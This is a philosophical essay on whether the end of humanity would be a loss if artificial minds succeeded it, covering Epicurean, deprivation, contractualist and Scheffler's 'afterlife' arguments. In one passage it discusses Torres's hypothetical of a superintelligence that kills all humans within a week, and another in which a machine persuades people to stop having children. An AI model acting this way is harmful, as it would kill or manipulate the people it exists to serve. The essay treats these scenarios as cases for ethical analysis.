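# Should we mourn the end of humanity if artificial minds succeed it?

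## What it would mean for humanity to end and be succeeded

Humanity is extinct when no member of the species *Homo sapiens* is alive, whatever else exists. For most of Western history few people thought this possible, and philosophers have asked in a sustained way whether and why it would be bad only in the last few decades. Artificial intelligence complicates the question because humans might build minds that outlast them. A successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes humanity's place after humans are gone. It could in principle continue science, music and friendship, or do nothing that any human would recognise as worth doing.

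Many people think there would be something to regret in the end of humanity beyond the deaths of individual people, and many of them also think it matters a good deal whether anyone comes afterwards. It is not obvious what that further loss would be, since every human dies anyway and species normally go extinct, and most people accept both facts. Biology cannot settle whether there is such a loss or whether successors matter, but it can help state the question, because everyday talk about "the survival of the species" rests on some mistakes.

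### How species end

By the standard definition, repeated in *The epistemological implications of species extinction*, a species is extinct when its last member has died. This is the normal fate of species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the share of all species that have ever existed and are now extinct at over 99%, and an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas puts it at 99.9%.

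Mammal species are fairly short-lived. In *Q&A*, the Oxford zoologist Robert May (2012) reproduced a table of average species lifespans from the fossil record: about 1 million years for mammals, 1 to 2 million for mammals of the Cenozoic (the era since the dinosaurs disappeared), and 11 million for invertebrates. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives an average of 2.3 million years for North American mammals of the Cenozoic, based on more than 3,000 fossil species. In *Parting ways*, D'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) use a range of 1.6 to 2.3 million years.

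*Homo sapiens* is young compared with these figures. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to the species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old, give or take 34,000. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks has questioned that assignment, telling Scientific American that the Jebel Irhoud people may have been evolving into modern humans or may just have kept older features. A less disputed skeleton, Omo I from Ethiopia, lay below a layer of volcanic ash. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (Vidal, Lane and colleagues, 2022) matched the chemistry of that ash to an eruption of the Shala volcano and dated the eruption to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000, so Omo I must be at least that old.

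Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction from how long humans have already survived. They assumed a constant yearly risk of extinction, μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), and they took a cautious 200,000 years for t. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in a million, and they rule out any higher rate. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Even the higher rate is a risk of only about 0.7% per century. The calculation covers only dangers that earlier humans also faced, which excludes nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and the paper concludes that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. Unlike the extinction of the trilobites, then, the end of humanity in the next few centuries would probably be at least partly caused by people.

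None of this turnover happens for the good of species. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when the individuals that carry them leave more surviving offspring than others do. A trait can spread this way even if it makes the whole population easier to wipe out, for example by tying every animal to a single food plant. Some biologists think selection also operates between groups, but that too depends only on which groups leave more descendants. Because natural selection is not directed toward preserving species or replacing them with better ones, the theory of evolution gives humans no reason to preserve themselves or to make way for machines.

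### Dying out and turning into something else

Some species, such as the dodo, vanish without leaving descendants. Others vanish because their descendants have changed so much that biologists give them a new name. Biologists call this second kind pseudoextinction. Every member of the old species is gone, but its lineage, or line of descent, never broke. May gives the example of the series of differently named species through which the small early mammal *Eohippus* became today's horse. This textbook favourite is perhaps too neat, since nobody can be sure that modern horses descend from *Eohippus* and not from a related species. But pseudoextinction is fairly common. The palaeontologist David Archibald estimated that it accounted for as many as a quarter of the recorded extinctions in three groups of early mammals.

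Human prehistory contains both kinds of ending. Genetic evidence places the last common ancestor of living humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans (an extinct Asian sister group of the Neanderthals) between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026). No member of that ancestral population is alive, but it would be strange to mourn it as a lost people, because we are its descendants. Other human species came to a harsher end, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

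When one species turns into another, the date of the change depends partly on when we start using the new name. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017) reports that it was unclear whether the modern human form appeared quickly around 200,000 years ago or developed gradually over 400,000 years. If the change was gradual, no generation would have noticed it.

Artificial minds fit neither pattern well. Humans would build them rather than give birth to them, so this would not be pseudoextinction in the biologist's sense, but a civilisation that left such minds behind would not have ended like the dodo. In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres used "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* and "final extinction" for the same event when no successors take its place. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*,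 however, Torres used "terminal" for the outcome without successors and "phyletic extinction" for our becoming a new posthuman species. *'Humanity'* points out that philosophers also disagree about what "humanity" refers to, and on some definitions artificial successors would be part of it.

### Five cases

People arguing about "extinction" often confuse each other because they are picturing different events. Five cases, which differ in how humans end or what comes next, help make clear which event an argument is about.

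- In the no-successor case, humans die out and no other civilisation follows. How they die is left open, and may be quite gentle. The case isolates absence: if something is bad here beyond the dying, it must lie in what no longer exists.
- In the killing case, artificial minds kill all humans and then flourish. What follows may be as splendid as one likes. The case isolates the way in which humans end, and tests whether a good sequel can make up for it.
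- In the dwindling case, humans freely have fewer children over centuries until none are left, while conscious artificial minds flourish beside them. Nobody dies early and nobody forces anyone. With violence gone and a thriving civilisation still in place, the case isolates the loss of humans as such.
- In the transformation case, people change themselves step by step, or are copied into computers, until no biological human remains. There is no last generation in the usual sense, only people who are less and less like us. The case isolates membership of a biological species from the continuity of a way of life.
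- In the unconscious-successor case, humans are gone and the machines that remain have no experiences. From outside, the machines might look busy and even cultured: they could run laboratories and compose symphonies. The case isolates consciousness, since nobody would be there to enjoy or suffer any of it.

These cases are deliberately simplified. A real succession would probably mix them, with some people transforming themselves, others having no children, and perhaps some coercion. It might also be hard to tell from outside which case had occurred, because a conscious successor and an unconscious one could behave alike.

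### Bad, wrong, or a cause for grief

"Should we mourn?" can sound like one question, but three different ones hide in it.

One question is whether a world in which humans have ended would be worse than one in which they go on. Another is whether it would be wrong to bring that about or let it happen. If an asteroid killed everyone, the outcome could be terrible even though no one had done wrong. Conversely, suppose humans were killed and replaced by artificial minds whose lives were so good that the world was better overall. Killing eight billion people to get there could still be a monstrous wrong, just as most people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

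Torres's questionnaire for philosophers, which Daily Nous publicised, covered whether extinction would be good or bad and whether causing or allowing it would be right or wrong. But one reader noticed an ambiguity in the statement that a world without humanity would be good. It could mean that such a world is good in itself, or only that it is better than a world with humans in it. These are different claims, because a quick death may be better than another month of agony without being good.

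The questions about outcomes and conduct are connected. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that people disagree about what would make extinction so bad, and therefore about what grounds our moral reasons to prevent it. If it would be bad because future happiness would be lost, we have reason to protect whatever beings will be happy, but if humanity matters for its own sake, we have reason to protect humans in particular.

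An emotion is fitting when it suits its object, as fear suits danger and grief suits loss, whether or not it is useful or pleasant. A daughter may fittingly grieve for a father who dies at ninety-five, even though nobody did wrong and she would not call the world worse because he aged and died as people normally do. People have also grieved for species. May quotes the American conservationist Aldo Leopold on the passenger pigeon, whose last member, Martha, died in captivity. Leopold accepted that the efforts that destroyed the pigeons had also left later Americans better housed and fed, but he still grieved, partly because he was unsure that people had gained from the exchange.

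Replacing humans with artificial minds might resemble the loss of the pigeons, except that people were still around to miss the pigeons. After human extinction, only the successors could mourn, if they were capable of it, so humans would have to grieve in advance.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as writers on death distinguish dying from being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both. Similarly, someone may care about how the last humans die but be indifferent to the absence of humans afterward.

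Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least in so far as the process caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres's three families of view differ over what, if anything, the state of being extinct adds to that badness.

| Family of view | Badness of the state (S) | What happens to total badness once the last human dies |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | zero | it levels off |
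| Further-loss | positive | it jumps upwards |
| Pro-extinctionist | negative | it falls |

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how it comes about, and being extinct is not bad in itself. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science, or unfinished projects. For example, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had no objection to celibacy in general, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think it would be better, on the whole, if our species ended. They have included philosophical pessimists, who think life is not worth living, and radical environmentalists. Most of them reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction".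 Some pro-extinctionists want nothing to follow humanity, while others want something better to replace it.

In 2025 Torres applied the scheme to artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In the main scenario the machine improves itself, kills everyone on Earth within a week by means nobody understands, and uses the atoms of their bodies for its own goals. Torres doubts this is likely and uses the scenario only to see what each family would object to.

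Equivalence theorists object strongly to the slaughter, since the death of more than eight billion people would be the largest catastrophe possible. Torres, who leans towards this family of views, adds that the victims might suffer in a way that victims of lesser disasters do not, because they could not comfort one another with the thought that it is not the end of the world. But Torres also imagines a machine that persuades everyone, by honest philosophical argument, to have no children, so that the species fades out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection to that. An instant and painless killing falls in between, and their verdict depends on whether death can harm a person who never feels it coming.

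Further-loss theorists would call even the peaceful fading a tragedy, and many would say the loss of the future far outweighs the horror of the massacre. Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the massacre but welcome the fading, and they would think the world would be better in either case once no humans remained.

For the further-loss family, though, Torres considers only a machine without moral worth of its own. This is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out the hard cases, in which the successor is conscious and flourishes. If S is positive because happiness is lost, a happy successor could bring S down to zero or below, and a further-loss theorist might not be troubled by the dwindling case, but if S is positive because humans in particular are absent, a successor changes little. Further-loss views therefore differ more on whether it matters who comes next than Torres's three-way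 division suggests. An equivalence theorist, by contrast, can say that a successor's life is good or bad in itself and has no bearing on whether our extinction was bad.

### Outcomes, status and attachment

Part of that variation comes from axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. Some axiologies add up all the welfare in the world, regardless of whose it is. Others count only what is good or bad for particular people, so that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Two people can agree on every fact about the no-successor case and still disagree about how bad it is because they rank outcomes by different rules.

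A second source of disagreement is moral status. A being has moral status when what happens to it matters morally for its own sake. People can wrong a child or a dog, but not a hammer. Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity for experience. On that view, the machines in the unconscious-successor case would have no moral status, however clever they were. Others think that agency or rationality might be enough. If artificial minds have moral status, their flourishing counts morally, and so does any harm that humans do to them.

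The last distinction is between impartial and partial reasons. Impartial reasons hold for anyone. If an act would prevent agony, any bystander has a reason to do it. Partial reasons depend on who one is and what one is attached to. A mother has reasons to look after her own son that a stranger lacks, even if she doesn't believe he is worth more than other children. Humans may have a similar relation to humanity, though it is disputed whether anyone can owe loyalty to a species. In the dwindling case, someone who admits only impartial reasons will compare the lives and achievements on each side and may find that nothing has been lost. Someone who also gives weight to partial reasons can accept that comparison and still want there to be human children.

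## The view that the end of a species is no special loss

Equivalence views draw support from an old argument about individual death. If death is not bad for the person who dies, then perhaps extinction is not bad for the species, and a peaceful end to humanity would not be a misfortune.

### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because good and bad require awareness and death is the end of awareness. He left several steps unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills them in, roughly as follows:

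1. The only things that are good or bad for a person in themselves are her pleasant and painful experiences.
2. Her death is not an experience, so it is not bad for her in itself.
3. Anything that is not bad in itself can be bad for her only by causing her experiences that are.
4. When she is dead she no longer exists, so her death causes her no experiences.
5. Her death is therefore not bad for her.

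The argument is about being dead, and its premises are consistent with a painful death being bad while it lasts. Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius argued that the wars with Carthage, which shook the whole world, caused us no distress because we were not yet born, and that the time after our deaths would trouble us just as little.

Applied to a species, the argument is that the absence of humans could be bad for humans only if some human were there to undergo it, and after the last death there is none. A post on a BMJ blog argues nearly the same thing, that extinction might be bad impersonally, if it meant no more good lives, but not personally, since nobody would suffer. On this argument, extinction by killing would still be just as horrible, but the horror would end when the last victim died.

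Conscious successors who had known humans might miss us and be worse off for it, but Epicurus could still say that we had suffered no misfortune.

His premises are open to doubt even when applied to individuals. In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), Jeff McMahan imagines a man on holiday on a remote island. The man's life's work collapses at home on Friday, and a shark kills him on Sunday, before the news can reach him. Most people would say that something terrible happened to him on Friday, although he never experienced it. An Epicurean could drop the requirement that a misfortune be experienced and require only that the person exist when it happens, as this man did. But then the same collapse would be no misfortune for him if it came an hour after his death, which is hard to believe. McMahan thinks most of us will reject even this weaker requirement, because death itself is such a clear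 counterexample to it.

### What a death takes away

The standard reply to Epicurus is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes away good life she would have had. The measure is a subtraction:

badness of a death for a person = value of her life without this death − value of her life with it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by 5 bad ones. If we count each good year as 2 and each bad year as −2, for illustration, her death deprived her of 50 − 10 = 40. With 25 bad years and then 5 good ones, the total would be −40, and dying at 25 would have been good for her. Death can be bad for her even if she never feels the loss, just as an anaesthetic can be bad for someone simply because she sleeps through a celebration she would have enjoyed.

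Critics ask when Hilda is worse off, given that she no longer exists. One answer is that the comparison between the two totals is timelessly true, just as 6 is less than 7. A defender of the further-loss view can give the same answer, and so doesn't need to identify a time after the last human dies when extinction is bad.

The subtraction is harder to apply to a species, because it requires a life that has a level of welfare. A shoe has no level of welfare, not even zero, because it cannot fare well or badly. *Homo sapiens* seems to have none either, because only its members feel anything. So if extinction deprives anyone, it must be someone other than the species.

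The end of the species could be a loss for the last people. On this account, the killing case involves more than eight billion losses, most of them very large, but each would be just as large if the victim's neighbours had survived. Toby Handfield argues similarly in *A good exit* that prolonging the last human's life would be good for her and would also prolong the species, but that we would have just as much reason to do it if she were not the last. In the dwindling case, the last people live out their full lives, so they lose no years.

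The people who would have been born are no better candidates for victims of extinction. McMahan points out that never existing, unlike death, does not happen to anyone.

One could argue that extinction is bad even if it is bad for no one. McMahan suggests, as a fallback for readers still persuaded by Epicurus, that death may be "quasi-impersonally" bad because it excludes something that would have been good for a person, even if its absence is bad for no one. This account applies to extinction too, but only if the world is worse for lacking additional good lives. Longtermists rely on that claim, but it is contested, and flourishing successors would also have good lives. The deprivation account can therefore refute Epicurus in Hilda's case without showing that the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths involved.

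### Extinction now or extinction later

Even if a species can be deprived of something, we still need to know what it would have had otherwise. Handfield answers that the alternative to extinction is later extinction. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot to live on millions of years earlier. Settlers around similar stars would meet the same fate, and the universe will eventually run short of usable energy, so extinction cannot deprive humanity of an eternal future.

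McMahan says much the same about individuals. If Hilda had not died at 25, she would have died of something else later, so her loss is finite. But a finite loss can still be enormous. Five billion years is about 16,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, even counting from the Jebel Irhoud fossils.

How bad an early extinction would be depends on which alternative we compare it with, and the same puzzle arises for individual deaths. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a young woman who steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If we imagine that she didn't die that day but change as little else as possible, the bus still hits her, and she dies of her injuries a few weeks later. Her death then seems to have deprived her of only a few miserable weeks. By the same reasoning, if a pandemic wipes out humanity, the nearest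 alternative may be that a handful of people survive another winter, and no extinction could ever be much of a loss.

Mogensen adopts McMahan's solution, which is to remove the whole cause and keep as much of the earlier history as possible. We compare the woman's death with a life in which no bus hit her, and human extinction with a future in which the pandemic never began. This is sensible, although some causes are hard to remove. Mogensen gives the example of climate change, because a history with no warming would be too unlike our own. The same difficulty would arise if machines killed people after people had depended on them for decades.

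A different problem arises when something else would soon have caused the same death. In another of McMahan's examples, a bus kills Joe, who unknowingly had a disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan concludes that the bus deprived him of at most those two months. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) objects that this kind of reasoning would imply that a murderer who kills a man at noon does him hardly any harm if hit men would have killed him that evening. The same problem would arise for humanity if machines killed everyone a year before an engineered virus would have done so.

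McMahan's reply seems right for that case. Joe lost a long future to the bus and the disease together, just as humanity would have lost its future to the machines and the virus together. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* argues instead that death harms us by destroying our vital powers, whatever future we would have had. That explains why the murder at noon is a serious harm, but it gives little support to the view that extinction is a further loss, because the last people in the dwindling case keep their powers for as long as anyone does.

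### Does it matter which generation is last?

James Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that if humanity must end at some point, it does not matter from an impersonal standpoint when it does. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will suffer because no one will carry on what they care about. Lenman compares their dismay to that of people who had counted on having children and find that they cannot. But some generation will suffer this misfortune whatever we do, and he thinks the timing makes "no very obvious difference" impersonally.

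Lenman rejects the natural objection that humanity would be dying young, arguing that a species has no youth. Our own period will count as early if humans last for countless millennia and late if they vanish tomorrow. Individuals grow up and grow old, but human history has no set course that an early end would interrupt, unless we believe it is heading towards some grand goal.

Handfield agrees, and imagines two species to show why. One has about as many members at any time as New York City and dies out fairly soon, while the other has about as many as the English town of Swindon and lasts far longer. Each life in one species can be paired with a life of equal quality in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history, and it is hard to find one. But both species have the same total number of lives, whereas postponing our own extinction would normally add lives.

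*Unfinished Business* develops a better objection from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that humanity would leave important business unfinished if it ended soon. The objection does not assume that humanity has a natural lifespan. A novelist who dies with one chapter left to write has left something undone, whether at thirty or at ninety. How much the objection counts against a succession would depend on what was left unfinished. Artificial minds might well complete our physics, but they could hardly reconcile two hostile peoples who no longer existed.

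Lenman's argument also leaves out the people who are about to be last. Handfield replies that postponement always benefits them. He writes the wellbeing of generation *i*, in a history with *n* generations, as

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where p_i stands for private goods, such as pleasure, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s_i(n) for shared goods, which it gets from later generations that carry on its undertakings. Say that every generation has private goods worth 5, and shared goods worth 3 if anyone follows it. If generation 10 is the last, it gets 5. If it has children, it gets 8 and generation 11 gets 5. Generation 11 has the bad luck to be last, but without that luck it would not have existed, so it is no worse off than it would have been. Generation 11 then has the same reason to have children, and so on.

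Lenman could accept all of this. Exactly one generation ends up with 5 in either history, so the longer history only moves the misfortune of being last to a later generation. It does make generation 10, which actually exists and has to decide, better off. It also contains one more generation living at 8, and whether that improves the world is again the question about additional lives.

Handfield predicts that the two kinds of reason will eventually conflict. If conditions became so bad that generation 11 would have private goods worth −20, generation 10 would still gain 3 by having children, so its partial reasons would favour going on while impartial reasons favoured stopping. His argument makes the modest assumption that sufficiently wretched lives make the world worse. It also requires the misery to be permanent, since otherwise later generations might flourish enough to make up for it.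 He relies on the dying stars to make it permanent. He suspects that people in this position would be slow to see that it was time to stop.

This is a prediction about the very distant future. Handfield says that there would be some chance of recovery even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, and that we should keep an open mind about how well later people might live. His argument gives no reason to welcome extinction this century.

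Artificial successors fit into the model fairly easily, because Handfield says it depends on cultural continuity and not on biological descent. We would gain nothing if unrelated aliens happened to produce the works we had hoped for from our descendants, but minds that grew up within human culture could count as the next generation. The last humans in the dwindling case would then keep their shared goods. Artificial minds might also delay the tragic conflict, if they could live well on an Earth too hot for people. In the killing case, the shared goods could be sharply negative, since Handfield thinks that vicious injustice by our descendants would detract from our own lives. In the unconscious-successor case, the machines have no private goods, and it is unclear whether they would be continuing a human project or only imitating the activity.

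Handfield finds little else that would make a later end better. He imagines a meteorite that destroys humanity and all its works. He then imagines a second history in which the contents of the Uffizi Gallery survive for a time with nobody to see them, but only if one person is kicked hard in the shins beforehand. He cannot believe that the paintings would be worth the kick. If successors were there to enjoy them, the paintings would be worth much more than that.

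### Whom would extinction wrong?

It remains to ask whether people may let humanity end. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approached this as a contractualist. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and the grounds for rejecting it must lie in what it would do to individual people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons against extinction:

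- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

Under contractualism, the only valid objections to extinction are that it causes people pain or death, or psychological trauma. A person whom extinction would kill has an obvious complaint, and so does someone who despairs at the prospect of having no successors. People who are never born bear no burden and have no standpoint from which to reject anything. The loss of civilisation, apart from its effects on people's lives, is a loss to the world, but it gives no particular person a complaint.

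On this reasoning, the killing case wrongs more than eight billion people, and the splendid future that follows does not excuse it. The dwindling case is wrong only if it leaves people in serious distress. Some readers will think this too permissive. Suppose a generation had a painless, universal infertility that they could cure if each person put up with a mild headache, and nobody minded being last. On this view, they seem to do nothing wrong if they decline the cure. A contractualist can accept that and add that the outcome might still be very bad, since the theory concerns only what we owe to one another.

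Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears. Many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument assumes that we can wrong the dead, which Epicurus would have rejected and McMahan's island case makes easier to accept. It is weaker if artificial successors flourish, but only if the people who made the sacrifices would have recognised such minds as their posterity, and a soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom might not have.

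Conscious successors would have complaints if humans mistreated them, but a machine that is never built has no complaint, just as a child who is never conceived has none. A contractualist who thinks it would not be wrong for humanity to die out by not having children should therefore think the same about humanity dying out without creating successors.

### All species die

The argument from natural selection is that species normally end, no species has a special place in evolution, and it would be vain to make an exception of our own.

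Something can be normal and still be harmful. For most of history the death of a small child was common, and parents still grieved. People die of natural causes every day, but it is still wrong to poison someone. Conservationists know that extinction is normal, yet the biologist Michael Soulé asserted that the untimely extinction of species is bad. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, reviews the grounds philosophers might give for agreeing with him.

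Normality may still affect how sorry we should feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised the possibility that a limitation normal to our species, such as mortality, is not a misfortune. McMahan holds that ageing and death are misfortunes for everyone, including those who live longest, but that how much we pity people should depend on what they could reasonably expect. We do not pity a man because he cannot visit distant parts of the universe, however much he wants to. On McMahan's view, we might regret that humanity must end some day without finding this tragic, and think quite differently about its ending in 2150. The evolutionary argument supports at most being calm about humanity's eventual end.

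Lucretius wrote that the old must give way to the new because later generations need the material to grow. This consolation fails if humanity has no successor, since there is no later generation to use the material. An advocate of artificial successors might revive it, but Lucretius was describing generations that could arise only at the expense of earlier ones. Minds that run on computers do not need our bodies, and in the case where humanity dwindles, they already flourish alongside us.

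### A person's death and a species' end

The comparison between persons and species has carried much of the argument so far, and it is sound only in some respects.

| | A person's death | The end of a species | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process and the state that follows | Dying may be painful; the dead feel nothing | Going extinct may be painful; afterwards no member feels anything | Yes |
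| The alternative | A later death | A later extinction | Yes |
| Who loses | Someone with a welfare of her own | A species has no welfare apart from its members' | No |
| A natural course of life | Childhood, maturity and old age | An average duration, but no such stages | Only loosely |
| Who is left | Usually other people | No other members | No |

The most important difference between ordinary death and human extinction is that extinction leaves no other people behind. When a woman dies, other people usually bury her, bring up her children and finish some of what she began. Many of the ordinary consolations for death depend on this. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Someone can therefore accept her own death because life will go on without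 her and still not accept extinction.

A successor could restore part of this. Finkelman reports a distinction in *On the Death of Species* between a species that has no living members and one for which the information needed to bring it back is also gone. Artificial minds that preserved human genomes would keep humanity from being extinct in the stronger sense, and they might one day raise human children again. They could also do some of what human survivors do. In the dwindling case, the last man might die beside an artificial friend of sixty years who knew his jokes and had promised to look after the garden.

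## The view that our own projects depend on people who come after us

Most people expect others to outlive them and seldom think about how much they rely on this. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that in one respect people rely on the survival of others more than on their own. Scheffler does not believe in life after death, and by the "collective afterlife" he means only the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks how the prospect of human extinction would affect people alive now if it did not shorten their lives.

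### Two ways for the world to end

Suppose you will live to a normal age, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks nearly everyone would be dismayed, even though they would not be there to see it, and that few would first weigh the end of torture and injustice against the end of friendship and joy. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences and about more than getting the best overall outcome. He also thinks that valuing something involves, almost by definition, wanting it to last.

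The news would also change how people spent their remaining years. Fewer would want children. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the people it would save over a long time. A cancer researcher who knew about the asteroid would see less reason to go to the laboratory, would care less whether the experiments worked, and might stop thinking the work worthwhile. The same would be true of engineers who make bridges safer in earthquakes, and perhaps of novelists, who write for readers.

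Some of this dismay is horror at the violent deaths of people we love. To exclude that horror, Scheffler considers universal infertility, the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). Nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years, everyone can live out a normal lifespan, and the species will end when the youngest people die. This is the no-successor case from the last generation's point of view. In the novel, most people become apathetic and lose interest even in sex, which Scheffler finds broadly plausible. He suggests that people think of a good life as having a place in a series of generations, so even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might not mean the same to people who knew that no generation would follow theirs.

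His prediction, which he calls the afterlife conjecture, is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. The conjecture allows exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still want friends. Someone playing Monopoly might want to put a hotel on her square as much as ever, because the hotel never mattered outside the game.

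### Why strangers might matter more than we do

Scheffler then compares this reaction with how people live with their own mortality:

1. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and everyone knows it.
2. This knowledge does not stop most people from valuing their projects. Researchers cheerfully look for cures that they do not expect to see.
3. The knowledge that nobody would be born after them would stop people from valuing many of those projects.
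4. For people now alive, the two situations differ only in whether new people will be born.
5. So people's ability to value things depends more on humanity's survival than on their own survival or that of the people they love.

In this respect, Scheffler says, people we will never know matter more to us than we do ourselves. He mainly means that our projects depend on them. This does not imply that most people would make great sacrifices for posterity, although Scheffler says he would rather die early than live on as the only human on Earth.

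Scheffler considers two simpler explanations of the despair. The first is that people in an infertile world would only fear having nobody to look after them in old age. He answers that they would still despair if robots could provide the care. The second is that they would be upset only because they had grown up expecting humanity to go on. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both replies are plausible, but they are guesses, and James's novel is weak evidence for them. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that society breaks down in the book partly because people hoard goods for their old age, and that in the film version the fighting continues even after a baby is born.

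The last generation might also be mistaken to lose confidence. Scheffler therefore separates whether their activities would seem less valuable from whether they would actually be less valuable. Suppose an all-powerful being offered them either a real collective afterlife or a drug that made them falsely believe in one. They would not think these equally good, which suggests they think the value of their activities depends on later people actually existing. Scheffler thinks they would be right about the cancer cure, but he is less sure about a historian's research on the Bulgarian army.

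### Reasons of attachment

Scheffler, in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), developed these observations into four kinds of reason to care about what happens after us.

- Reasons of interest: the value of many of our activities depends on humanity's surviving long after us.
- Reasons of love: many people love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction.
- Reasons of valuation: people value other things, such as beautiful singing and hilarious jokes, that would disappear with humanity.
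- Reasons of reciprocity: future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for the value of much that we do.

All of these start from what people already care about, so people can have them without a theory of which populations are best.

In a review of the book, Hilary Greaves objects that if reasons of interest are about making our own lives better, it is grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that, in that case, reasons of interest add little to the others. She also thinks that reasons of love and valuation mostly describe our concern without justifying it, so the question "why worry about future generations?" becomes "why love humanity?"

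This is a serious problem for anyone trying to persuade someone who feels no such love. It matters less to whether people who do feel it would have something to mourn, since a father can grieve for his daughter without first proving that she deserves his love. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that attachment to humanity supports Scheffler's conclusion better than the wish to contribute to its future does. The difference matters if artificial minds succeed us, because they might benefit from our contributions, but someone who loves humanity might not be able to transfer that love to them.

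### Does value need an endless future?

Mark Johnston, in Boston Review, compares Scheffler's picture to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. If human lives could have value only when later human lives did too, the last generation's lives would have no value, because nobody would come after them. Their parents' lives would then have had no value either, and so on back to the first humans. Since humanity will end some day, this would mean that nobody has ever lived a valuable life.

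Johnston concludes that we should reject the assumption. People take joy in food, music, conversation and their children, and these joys are worthwhile even without posterity. He considers the weaker claim that humanity needs only some future, valuable or not, but doubts that anyone could comfortably settle for it. A future in which Mafia-like families fought one another across the galaxy would be about as demoralising as no future at all.

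Scheffler's lectures contain the beginnings of a reply. He thinks people need humanity to last for a long and healthy period after they die, but not for ever. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away. If it were due soon after Alvy's natural death, he might be right to stop. The two cases seem to differ because most projects need only a finite future to achieve their aims. A cure that saved people from cancer for ten thousand years would have done nearly everything its discoverer could have hoped for. Scheffler himself is not sure that there is a reason for the difference, and suspects that we cannot fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

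A long horizon is not enough to answer Johnston, though. If a life had value only when a hundred valuable generations followed it, the last hundred generations would live without value, and the regress would start again from there. It stops only if the last people's lives keep some value of their own. Suppose every generation has goods worth 5 that do not depend on later people, and up to 3 more in proportion to how many of the next hundred generations exist. The last generation gets 5, a generation with fifty after it gets 6.5, and any generation with at least a hundred after it gets 8. Every generation's life then has value, so the regress does not start. This is compatible with the afterlife conjecture, which covers many activities but not all. It is harder to reconcile with Scheffler's broader suggestion that the very idea of things mattering would be insecure without a human future.

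### Two losses in one story

Hiller mainly objects to the comparison between humanity's survival and our own. In the infertile world, nobody new will be born and everyone alive will die, and people are reacting to both facts.

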